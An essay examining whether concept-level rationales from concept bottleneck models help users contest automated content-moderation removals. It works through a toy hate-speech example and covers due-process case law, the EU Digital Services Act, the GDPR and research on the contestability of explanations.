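# Whether concept-level rationales help people contest automated moderation decisions

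## What a concept-level rationale is and what contesting a decision takes

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules on what people post there. Software now does much of this work. According to company figures reported by Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI did half of its content review by June 2026 and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

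Some moderation decisions are wrong, and users can appeal. By February 2026 users in the EU had contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems. The platforms overturned around 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). This share is the reversal rate, the fraction of decided appeals in which the original decision changes.

A user who wants to contest a removal needs some idea of what went wrong. One proposal is to show the user the intermediate judgements behind the decision. These judgements are about concepts, which are human-readable properties such as "names a protected group" or "quotes an insult in order to condemn it". A concept-level rationale lists the concepts a system found present or absent and explains how they led to the decision. Whether it helps anyone correct an error depends partly on how the system works and partly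 on what happens after the user reads it.

### From post to appeal

A removal usually starts with a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Meta (2022) describes an AI model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human staff. The platform then notifies the user. EU law requires a statement of reasons, a notice that explains to users any restriction on their content or account.

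The notice often links to an appeal form. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), an appeal can take a single click or can include free text in which the user explains the context. A single click attracts more appeals with little chance of success, while a longer form deters people who doubt that anyone will listen. The affected person who contests the decision is the appellant, and the person who decides the appeal is the reviewer. Reviewers commonly use the same tools as in the original review, and on some platforms they get almost no extra information. That keeps decisions consistent, but TSPA notes that it also makes the appeal more likely to repeat an error caused by the original process.

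Users who lose an appeal can sometimes take the case outside the platform. The Oversight Board, an independent panel, reviews a small number of Meta's decisions. In the EU, certified independent dispute bodies can review platform decisions out of court under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Platforms may also automate their own appeals. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it makes no such promise for appeals over single posts.

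Now take one wrongful removal. A user writes that a man on the bus called a religious minority "cockroaches", and that the other passengers should be ashamed of their silence. An automated system removes the post as hateful. The platform could send any of the following notices (the wording is illustrative):

- "We removed your post because it breaks our rules on hateful conduct."
- The same sentence, followed by a copy of the post with highlighting on the minority's name and on "cockroaches".
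- "We found that your post names a protected group and makes a dehumanising comparison. We did not find that it quotes an insult in order to condemn it. We remove dehumanising comparisons about protected groups unless the post quotes them to condemn them."

When a platform gives only the name of a rule, the user has to guess what triggered the decision. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, describes a case in which TikTok removed a video that warned about a trend for sinister images set outside homes and schools, and cited only its community guidelines. Illingworth supposes that the system detected threats against schools and missed the warning, but could not confirm this or find out whether a person had watched the video.

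Highlighting narrows the search to a few words, but those words are in the post, so the user has nothing to deny. The list of concepts includes a statement that the user can contradict, because the post does quote the insult in order to condemn it.

### Concept bottleneck models

A platform could produce such a list in more than one way. It could run an ordinary classifier and then have a second program describe the post in terms of concepts, in which case nothing guarantees that the listed concepts played any part in the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a design that ties the two together. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts concepts and then computes its decision from those predictions. An encoder g maps the input x (here, the post) to concept values c, and a predictor f maps those values to the decision y:

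y = f(g(x))

The predictor receives only the concept values, not the post itself, which is why the design is called a "bottleneck". To train one, developers need examples labeled with both the correct decision and the correct value for every concept.

This structure lets someone replace a predicted concept value with the right one, and the model then recomputes the decision. Researchers call this kind of concept correction an "intervention". Koh and colleagues tried it on a dataset of 36,369 knee x-ray records. Their model predicted ten clinical properties, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and from these a grade of arthritis severity between 0 and 3. Replacing two of the ten predictions with radiologists' values cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

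So accurate corrections can improve decisions. But the researchers took the true values from existing annotations, so nobody in the experiment had to notice an error or stood to gain from a false correction. In an appeal, the user has to spot the mistake and wants the post back whether or not the correction is true. A reviewer therefore has to check the proposed correction before anyone enters it.

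Correction can also fail for technical reasons. When Koh and colleagues trained a version that put heavy weight on the final grade and little on the concepts, inserting the true concept values slightly increased the error. They also warn that a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the predictor, can let a model keep using a judgement that someone has just corrected. Even without a side channel, a concept's internal value can contain information beyond what the concept's name describes, and this leakage can influence the decision.

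### The quoted insult, worked through

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy provides a realistic rule for the bus example. It prohibits comparing people to insects on the basis of any of ten protected characteristics, including religious affiliation. It also lets people share someone else's hateful speech to condemn it, provided their intention is clear; otherwise, Meta may remove the post.

A toy version of this rule needs three concepts, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. G stands for "names a protected group", D for "dehumanising comparison" and Q for "quoted to condemn". The predictor computes

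score = 2G + 2D − 3Q − 3

and the system removes the post if the score is above zero. For the bus post the encoder outputs G = 1, D = 1 and Q = 0. The G and D values are right, and the Q value is wrong.

| Concept values | G | D | Q | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicted them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 2 − 0 − 3 = 1 | Remove |
| With Q changed to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2 | Restore |
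| With G changed to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 − 3 = −1 | Restore |
| With D changed to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 0 − 3 = −1 | Restore |

The weights encode the policy of removing posts that both name a group and contain a dehumanising comparison, unless they quote the comparison to condemn it. Neither element is enough for removal on its own.

Any one of three changes would restore the post, but only the change to Q would be accurate. The user has to know which value is wrong, because the arithmetic doesn't show it. The rationale helps by narrowing the search to three candidates. It would equally help a user who meant the insult, by showing which value to dispute.

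Real models usually output something finer than 0 or 1. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a general form in which each concept gets a score that approximates the probability that it is present. Suppose the toy predictor uses such scores directly. With G and D both at 1, the total is 1 − 3Q, which reaches zero when Q is one third. A post with Q = 0.3 scores 0.1 and comes down, while one with Q = 0.4 scores −0.2 and stays up. If the platform rounds at one half for display, both posts show the same concepts ("quoted to condemn: no") but get opposite decisions. A yes-or-no list can therefore omit the difference that determined the decision, even in a model with a proper bottleneck.

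Meta allows some satirical posts that would otherwise break its rules, but the toy model has no concept for satire. If the post is satire, G = 1, D = 1 and Q = 0 could all be correct even though the removal is wrong, and no truthful correction to those values would fix it. The model has an incomplete concept set, meaning that its list omits a concept needed to decide correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this the typical case in real datasets, because developers can rarely foresee every concept that will matter and labelling each one is expensive. The appellant would have to argue that the list is missing an entry, which is harder than pointing to a wrong one.

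### Contestation, recourse and justification

Disputing the value of Q is an act of contestation, which means arguing that a decision already made was wrong and that the platform should reverse it. Recourse means changing one's own behaviour or circumstances to get a different decision in future. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether they concern a past decision or the next one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by their starting assumptions. A person seeking recourse takes the decision to be valid, while a person contesting it presumes that it may be incorrect.

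The difference affects what a notice should contain. The table shows that the bus post would have stayed up with D = 0, so the platform could truthfully advise the user to leave out the comparison with cockroaches next time. This recourse advice is bad for this user because it treats a permitted post as a violation and recommends cutting the words the user wrote the post to condemn. Contestation changes the system's finding about the post and leaves the post as it is.

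Both are separate from justifying the system as a whole. Huang and Grote use "justification" for whether a model is defensible for everyone it affects, which experts assess largely from its overall track record. A dispute from November 2026 shows how easily the two are confused. Meta employees had told the *Guardian* that the company's AI moderation often misses nuance and takes down permitted posts. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). That figure is a reason to prefer the new systems to human moderators, but not a reason to keep the bus post down, since a system with a low error rate may still have made an error here.

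Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. If the finding is "not quoted to condemn" but the post plainly quotes something to condemn it, that mismatch should be enough for a review. Whether the post is restored then depends on whether the reviewer agrees that the user's intention is clear.

### What must hold for a rationale to help

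For a concept-level rationale to get a wrong decision reversed, five conditions have to hold, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. The rationale is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the decision and does not merely sound plausible. If the system removed the bus post because "cockroaches" appears in so many hateful posts, whatever the value of Q, then an argument about Q misses the cause. Tests of models bear on this, especially tests in which researchers change a concept value and record whether the decision changes.
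2. The appellant understands it. The user has to know what "dehumanising comparison" covers, and has to see that one wrong finding about quotation outweighs two correct findings. Only studies of people can establish this.
3. It exposes the error. The list has to include the concept that the system got wrong, with the wrong value visible. Formal analysis can work out which errors an explanation is able to reveal, and accuracy tests of moderation classifiers measure how often concept values are wrong.
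4. The appeal channel accepts the argument. A one-click appeal has no room for "I was quoting him". The evidence here comes from law, from the notices and forms that platforms use, and from the rules of outside bodies.
5. The reviewer acts on it. Studies of reviewers and records of appeals bear on this.

The last two conditions can fail even when the error is obvious to the user. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* case, an Instagram user posted a poem as a series of eight images in January 2025. Automated systems flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and a moderator who could not see the other seven removed it. The user appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta restored the image only after the Board selected the case, concluding that the poem used the slurs to condemn anti-LGBTQ+ rhetoric.

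A notice with the finding "slur used to condemn: no" would have pointed this user to the right argument. But it would not have shown the reviewer the seven missing images or changed Meta's guidance, which lets reviewers consider a speaker's intent when it is clear from the content itself but does not require them to infer it. The Oversight Board called it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use without the whole poem.

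Because all five conditions are necessary, moderate weaknesses compound. If each held in 80% of cases (an invented figure), independently of the others, all five would hold in about 33% (0.8⁵). Good results on one condition are therefore weak evidence that the whole chain holds. Credit, health insurance and welfare decisions, which must state reasons, offer a comparison from outside moderation, because there the chain has run from the notice to the outcome of the appeal.

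An appeal can succeed without a rationale, because a reviewer may look at the post again and see the mistake. An out-of-court dispute body may also issue a default decision, which favours the user because the platform did not supply the content for review, without judging the user's argument. The roughly 30% of contested decisions that platforms in the EU overturned is therefore closer to a baseline than to a measure of how well explanations work. Measuring the effect of a rationale would require comparing similar wrongful removals in which some users received the list of concepts and others did not.

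## What due process and the law ask of a statement of reasons

Long before platforms used classifiers, courts had to decide what officials must tell people before taking something away from them. In the leading American cases, courts start from the purpose of this notice, which is to let people answer the case against them.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped people's welfare payments without first giving them a full hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitles recipients to a hearing before the payments end. They must get timely notice that details the reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present their own evidence. The official who decides should then state the reasons and the evidence behind them, to show that the decision rests on the rules and on the hearing. The reasons in the notice help the recipient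 prepare, and the reasons given with the decision provide a check on the official. If those reasons were plausible but untrue, the recipient would prepare for the wrong argument, and a decision made on other grounds would pass the check.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set limits on how much process people can demand. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court found the written procedure sufficient. It weighed three factors:

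1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure produces an error, and the probable value of an additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

The American guarantee binds governments, not private platforms, so the test applies to moderation only as an analogy, though a useful one. Losing one post usually matters less than losing disability benefits, but losing an account that provides someone's income may come close. A concept bottleneck model has already computed its concept values, so displaying them costs little. The larger costs are labelling the training data and paying reviewers to read more detailed appeals. Legal argument can't establish the safeguard's probable value, which depends on how often the concept values are wrong and how often users can show it.

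### From hearings to software

Danielle Citron, a law professor, applied this reasoning to automated government in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of her examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. She proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output, because people tend to trust it too much.

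A concept-level rationale resembles Citron's audit trail but explains less. In a benefits system built from written rules, the trail can record the rule that the program executed. A concept bottleneck model instead learns from examples how to recognise "quoted to condemn". For the bus post, in which a user quotes an insult to condemn it, the rationale would record that the model found no such quotation, but not why.

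People who get no usable reasons may have nothing to dispute. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Houston's school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and to end some of their contracts. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this secrecy violated due process because it left them without enough information to challenge their dismissals meaningfully.

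Lyons and colleagues find a better model in Australian administrative law, under which a person with standing to appeal a government decision can request a statement of reasons. The statement gives the findings on the material questions of fact, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. The concept list for the bus post covers the findings (the post names a protected group, makes a dehumanising comparison and does not quote to condemn) and the reasons (the rule that connects those findings to removal), but it omits the evidence. A user who reads "not quoted to condemn" doesn't learn whether the system overlooked the quotation or recognised it and missed the condemnation. Highlighted words would supply some of that evidence, which is an argument for showing them next to the concepts.

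Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify such rights by whether the law spells out the steps for contesting a decision or leaves them to a general standard, and by whether it provides only procedure or also substantive rights. A detailed notice is a procedural benefit. If the platform's policy had no exception for condemning an insult, an accurate list of concepts would only show the user in the bus post example why an appeal would fail.

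### The objection from scale

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, objects to treating a moderation decision like a small court case, as everything above does. She argues that this leads regulators to assume they can make platforms accountable by letting users have individual posts reviewed after the fact. In her view, the most important decisions come earlier, when platforms design their systems and choose trade-offs, and correcting errors one at a time doesn't address those decisions.

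The scale of automated removal strengthens her argument, because no appeal system can carefully examine more than a fraction of what a platform like TikTok takes down. *Mathews* also partly supports it, since the Court said that procedure should fit typical cases rather than rare exceptions.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, concedes much of this, agreeing that individual appeals at scale are often inadequate remedies, "coming too late and offering too little". But she argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who takes systems seriously has to consider them. She adds that treating individual and systemic approaches as alternatives endangers procedural protections that advocates fought hard to win. Douek criticizes appeals as theatre, and Klonick doubts that Douek's own proposals, which include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and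 audits, would avoid the same criticism. Kaminski and Urban had already taken a similar position to Klonick's, presenting the right to contest as an addition to systemic regulation.

Lyons and colleagues note that under Australian administrative law, individuals can seek review of decisions about them, while an ombudsman investigates faults that no single case would reveal. They suggest using audits to find such faults in algorithms.

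Concept-level rationales could connect individual appeals to system-wide fixes. If reviewers recorded which concept value they corrected, a thousand corrections to "quoted to condemn" would point engineers to a specific defect, which a thousand plain reversals would not. The record would still be skewed, because it would include only errors from appealed cases. Finding the rest requires random audits, which Douek's approach favours. Her critics have not answered this point, and better notices cannot remove the need for such audits.

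### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains both kinds of rule. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) describes it as due process regulation for companies, combined with incentives for everyone involved in moderation. Its provisions on individual decisions follow the order of a dispute, from the notice to the internal complaint to the outside body.

Article 17, in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, requires every hosting service to give affected users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts their content, payments, service or account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Exceptions cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, users whose contact details the provider lacks, and certain official orders. Husovec notes that nothing prohibits platforms from generating the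 statements automatically, and he expects the largest ones to do so.

Article 17 also requires the information to be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and to reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available appeals. A platform that already computes concept values can easily be more specific than one whose classifier outputs a single score, so adopting the more transparent design could hold a company to a higher legal standard. A platform with an opaque classifier might argue that it can't reasonably say more. The better reading is that both platforms must at least give enough detail for an effective appeal, but the text leaves room for the opaque platform's argument.

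Article 20 covers internal complaints and applies to online platforms other than most micro and small enterprises. Users have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The complaint system must "enable and facilitate" sufficiently precise and substantiated complaints, which is hard to do with a one-click form. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

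The platform must also give a reasoned decision on the complaint, made under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This requirement covers single posts as well as accounts, so it goes further than Meta's own promise about appeals. "Supervision" could mean that a person reads each complaint or that a person oversees a queue of automated recommendations. Husovec infers that the platform must at least respond properly to the objections the complainant raised, so a user who writes "the finding on quotation is wrong" would be owed an answer about quotation.

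Article 23 of the DSA partly guards against users who broke the rules but deny it anyway. It requires platforms to issue a warning and then suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified out-of-court dispute body of their choice, free of charge or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith and pays the body's fees if the user wins. Husovec calls this a system of second opinions that platforms cannot easily ignore. Article 21 does not expressly require the platform to give the body the classifier's internal record, so the body may learn only what the notice says about how the system reached its decision.

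Husovec expects the fees to encourage platforms to give better explanations when they reject reports of illegal content, so that fewer of the people who made those reports go to an outside body. Platforms have the same incentive when they remove a user's post. But a platform saves money whenever an explanation persuades someone not to appeal, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

### The concept list against Article 17

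The sample notice that listed concepts for the bus post explains the decision well, but it does poorly on nearly all the other minimum contents in Article 17.

| Required content | Does the concept list supply it? |
|---|---|
| Type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Only that the platform removes such posts |
| Facts and circumstances relied on, including where relevant whether someone reported the post | The findings, if the system really used them; nothing about a report |
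| Use of automated means, where applicable | No; "we found" could describe a person or a program |
| For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | Not needed here, since the platform applied its own terms |
| For breaches of terms, the contractual ground and why the content is incompatible with it | The explanation, but no reference to the policy |
| Ways to appeal | No |

The platform can easily fill most of the gaps with standard text: a link to its hateful conduct policy, a sentence about automation and a description of the appeal routes. A notice with only the name of a rule refers to the contractual ground but doesn't explain why the post is incompatible with it, and Article 17 requires both. The concept list supplies that explanation, which differs from post to post and so can't be standard text.

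Article 17 does not require concept-level rationales. A sentence from a moderator, such as "we read the comparison with cockroaches as your own view", would serve the same purpose and might be clearer.

### Data protection law and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fewer moderation decisions than the DSA. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 goes further than the DSA on explanation by adding a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

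Removing one post will often be too minor to qualify. Restricting an account is more likely to qualify, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of one user's account. Even where the right to contest applies, the regulation gives little detail on how it should work. Freiesleben and colleagues quote Kaminski and Urban, who call the right "barely articulated".

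Two EU Court of Justice rulings on credit scoring have clarified some of the details. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender draws on strongly. By analogy, a company that sells a moderation classifier might itself be making automated decisions if platforms follow its scores closely.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) bears more directly on rationales. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Unlike in the Houston teachers' case, a company that claims trade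 secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The Court's suggestion about different data has a weakness when applied to moderation. For the bus post, a platform could truthfully report all three changes that would have restored the post and still leave the user to work out which one corrects a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously. They argue that the right to express a point of view should let people submit evidence the model did not use, and that the right to an explanation may include a chance to test the model on alternative inputs. Submitting new evidence would help a satirist whose post was removed by a model with no concept for satire. Their reading is contestable, and they acknowledge that putting it into practice could be costly and expose proprietary information.

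The AI Act adds little for moderation. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only significant decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Ordinary content moderation is not listed. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on its definition of high risk, so it is unclear when the article will take effect in practice if the chapter is delayed. A companion proposal rewords the conditions under which GDPR Article 22 allows automated decisions.

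### Do the stated reasons have to be the real ones?

None of these provisions expressly requires a company to test whether its stated reasons match what caused the model's decision. The closest duty in the DSA is to give the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision". If the word "cockroaches" alone had triggered the removal of the bus post, a notice that gave the finding about quotation as a reason would be inaccurate, because the system hadn't relied on that finding.

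Article 17 also requires the platform to explain why the content "is considered" to break its terms. The same notice might meet this requirement, because it gives a coherent reason for regarding the post as a violation, however the classifier arrived at its score. A platform could defend a rationale written after the event on this basis. The words "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet* weaken that defence, but they concern only decisions within Article 22 of the GDPR. Under either law, a user who suspects that the reasons are untrue would need tests of the model to prove it, and a notice does not provide them.

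Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that even an accurate account of how a system works is not enough, because people affected by a decision also want to know why the system is right to decide as it does. They call the answer a justification, meaning an account of the norms and values behind a system's use, and distinguish it from text that merely rationalises a single output. They say a justification should state the values involved, give more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the person. Their two examples concern a planned Austrian system for rating jobseekers' employability. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification can harm people.

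In moderation, a justification might explain why the platform removes dehumanising comparisons and why it exempts people who condemn them. That could help the user who wrote the bus post see that the exception is meant for posts like theirs. But Kolářová and Schmude also recommend justifications because they can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. When the removal is a mistake, easier acceptance is harmful because the user agrees with the policy and doesn't notice that the platform has misapplied it. Their position paper gives design examples but doesn't test whether people contest decisions more accurately, so it doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

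*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the same ideas from interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The participants sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, and discussed a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. They often put the explanation cards into a single group, but placed the contestation cards under headings as different as "control", "appeals procedure", "rectification" and "auditing". Some participants did not know the research on "contestability", and one preferred the word "redress".

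The experts broadly agreed that people can't contest what they don't understand, but several doubted that individual appeals achieve much. They considered collective challenges better suited to faulty patterns of decisions, and found that option underdeveloped in EU law. One predicted that institutions which explained themselves properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". These opinions are informed, but they concern public-sector systems and come from a small group recruited partly through the researchers' own networks. They are better evidence of what regulators hope for than of what happens when someone appeals. One participant recalled that the EU's expert group on AI had made explainability a principle partly because it affects contestability, even though it "wasn't really possible 100%".

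## What an explanation can prove about a wrong decision

Much of the law on notices is based on the assumption that an explanation helps people contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues examined this assumption mathematically. They paired each of three common kinds of explanation with a reasonable intuition about how decisions should go, and worked out what follows when the two conflict. In each case, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case, not that the decision about that person is wrong.

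### What counts as a wrong decision

Their main example is lending. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe repayment in advance. It therefore predicts repayment from features, which are measured properties such as income or existing debt. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions about the same person i:

- The *normatively correct* decision follows the unobserved fact y, so d*(i) = y(i). The bank lends if the person really will repay.
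- The *epistemically correct* decision is the right one given the person's features. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with features x, and let τ be a threshold that the bank chooses. The bank lends if p(x) > τ.
- The *actual* decision uses a model's estimate p̂ and the features in the bank's records, x̃. Either can be wrong. The bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

"Normative" here refers to the decision maker's own principles, good or bad. The threshold sets how much risk of error the bank accepts. Someone who would have repaid can receive an epistemically correct refusal if too few people with the same features repay.

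In moderation, the unobserved fact is whether the post breaks the rules, and τ is how likely a violation must be before the platform removes the post. A reviewer can often settle whether a post breaks a rule by reading it. This gives appellants an advantage over loan applicants, because nobody can check on the day of a loan application whether the applicant will repay.

From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

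| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the fact | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one that the person's true features justify | Incorrect feature values; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors, plus a correct intuition |
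| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | LIME, plus a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the decision the person wants to reverse. The bottom two are weak grounds for reversing any decision, since most models make some errors.

### Why ordinary explanations fall short

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. People tend to expect very similar cases to get the same decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues call the continuity rule. Suppose the bus post would have stayed up with "roaches" instead of "cockroaches". If the two versions deserve the same treatment, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be allowing the "roaches" version rather than removing the original.

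The numerical counterexamples all use the same setup. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and their true probability of repayment equals x, so with a threshold of 0.5 the bank should approve people above the midpoint. The bank's model instead estimates that probability as 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x above it, so the bank approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and finds that someone at 0.26 would have been approved. The decisions are inconsistent, but the mistake is approving the person at 0.26, since both applicants are below 0.5 and should be refused.

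LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, runs a model on many slightly altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula's weights show which way each feature pushes the estimate near this case. People can compare these weights with an intuition about monotonicity, for example that a higher income should never make approval less likely. In the numerical model, LIME gives an applicant at x = 0.6 a slope of −2, although the true probability rises with x. The estimates are badly off (0.9 instead of 0.55 for someone at x = 0.55), yet every decision within 0.1 of this applicant is correct. LIME can therefore reveal a faulty estimate even when the decision is correct.

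An anchor is a condition that keeps a model's decision nearly constant across similar cases where it holds. Anchors can conflict with intuitions about which reasons are sufficient for a decision. For example, one model approves every applicant between 0.25 and 0.75, but a correct rule would reject anyone below 0.5. The conflict reveals that approving an applicant at 0.49 is wrong, but approving one at 0.55 is still correct.

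This last result doesn't hold when a correct rule covers the person's own case and the model decided the opposite, because the decision is then wrong by definition. In the counterexample, the rule doesn't cover the applicant at 0.55. Platforms publish rules that do cover the person's case, and Meta's exception for clear condemnation covers the bus post. But the exception and the text of the post together prove that error, and the anchor would add only an account of what the model relied on.

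The same problem arises with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant whom the model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not help, so something is wrong with the model. But the applicant might be a bad risk at either amount, in which case the refusal should stand.

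### Evidence about the case itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

The simplest error to prove is an incorrect feature value. If a bank recorded an applicant's employment status incorrectly, and the model approves the loan once the status is corrected, the bank should approve it. This proof assumes that the model decides correctly when given correct features, which the bank could reject only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, people would need to see the data held about them and be able to test the model on other inputs.

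Overruling evidence is information that the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. The accusation could have been reasonable given the features the model used and still be indefensible once the school sees the drafts. The supporting theorem is that an ideal model with more information makes no more errors on average than an ideal model with less. This is a good reason to accept new evidence, but it doesn't determine how much weight a particular draft deserves. The school has no model that covers every possible kind of evidence, so the student has to persuade a person.

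The third kind is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same case. Suppose a platform trains ten such models, and seven would remove a post while three would leave it up. Either three or seven of them are wrong, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that post.

This evidence seems weaker than the other two. The 30% applies to the choice of model, before its decision is known. If a user's post was removed, the model that judged it was one of the seven that would remove it, and if removal was right, that model made no mistake. Disagreement among the models, even an even split, is a good reason for a person to review the post, but it doesn't show what that person should decide.

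Disagreement between similarly trained models is also common in moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the training data. They kept the 35 versions that performed well enough. Across their experiments, about 30% of texts received conflicting decisions. A text counted as conflicting even if only one model's decision differed, so many of these disagreements may be lopsided, and several of the datasets were designed to be difficult. But the models also disagreed about some texts on which human annotators were unanimous. A user can't discover these disagreements from the deployed model alone, because finding them requires comparing its decisions with those of other models.

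Commercial systems differ even more. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A quoted insult raises a similar difficulty. However, these systems don't count as equally good models under the definition, because they don't come from the same selection process. Their disagreement may reflect different standards for hate speech as much as errors in applying a standard.

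Court records offer some support for the emphasis on evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 168 litigated disputes over algorithmic decisions and finds that the main obstacle was inaccessible evidence in 126 of them (75%) and not knowing the reason for the decision in only 7%. But people who don't know why a decision went against them may seldom sue, so lawsuits probably understate how often that is the main obstacle.

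### Which counterfactual, and who chooses it

Huang and Grote use a less demanding standard. They define contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand that a decision be revoked, and this information only has to be enough to trigger a review. By that standard, a nearby error could sometimes suffice. But they are pessimistic about counterfactuals for practical reasons, which they illustrate with three cases.

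Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was turned away after personality tests. The useful counterfactual is that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his condition lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. When a feature is plainly prohibited, as race is in hiring, one counterfactual can be enough, because relying on the feature is itself wrong. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical objections aside. Such a counterfactual helps less in moderation, because if the bus post would have stayed up had it named a different religion, the platform could restore consistency by removing both versions.

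In Huang and Grote's second case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and they say patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would reveal the pattern the model relied on, but he would need to know enough medicine to recognise that it doesn't fit him. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to show that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

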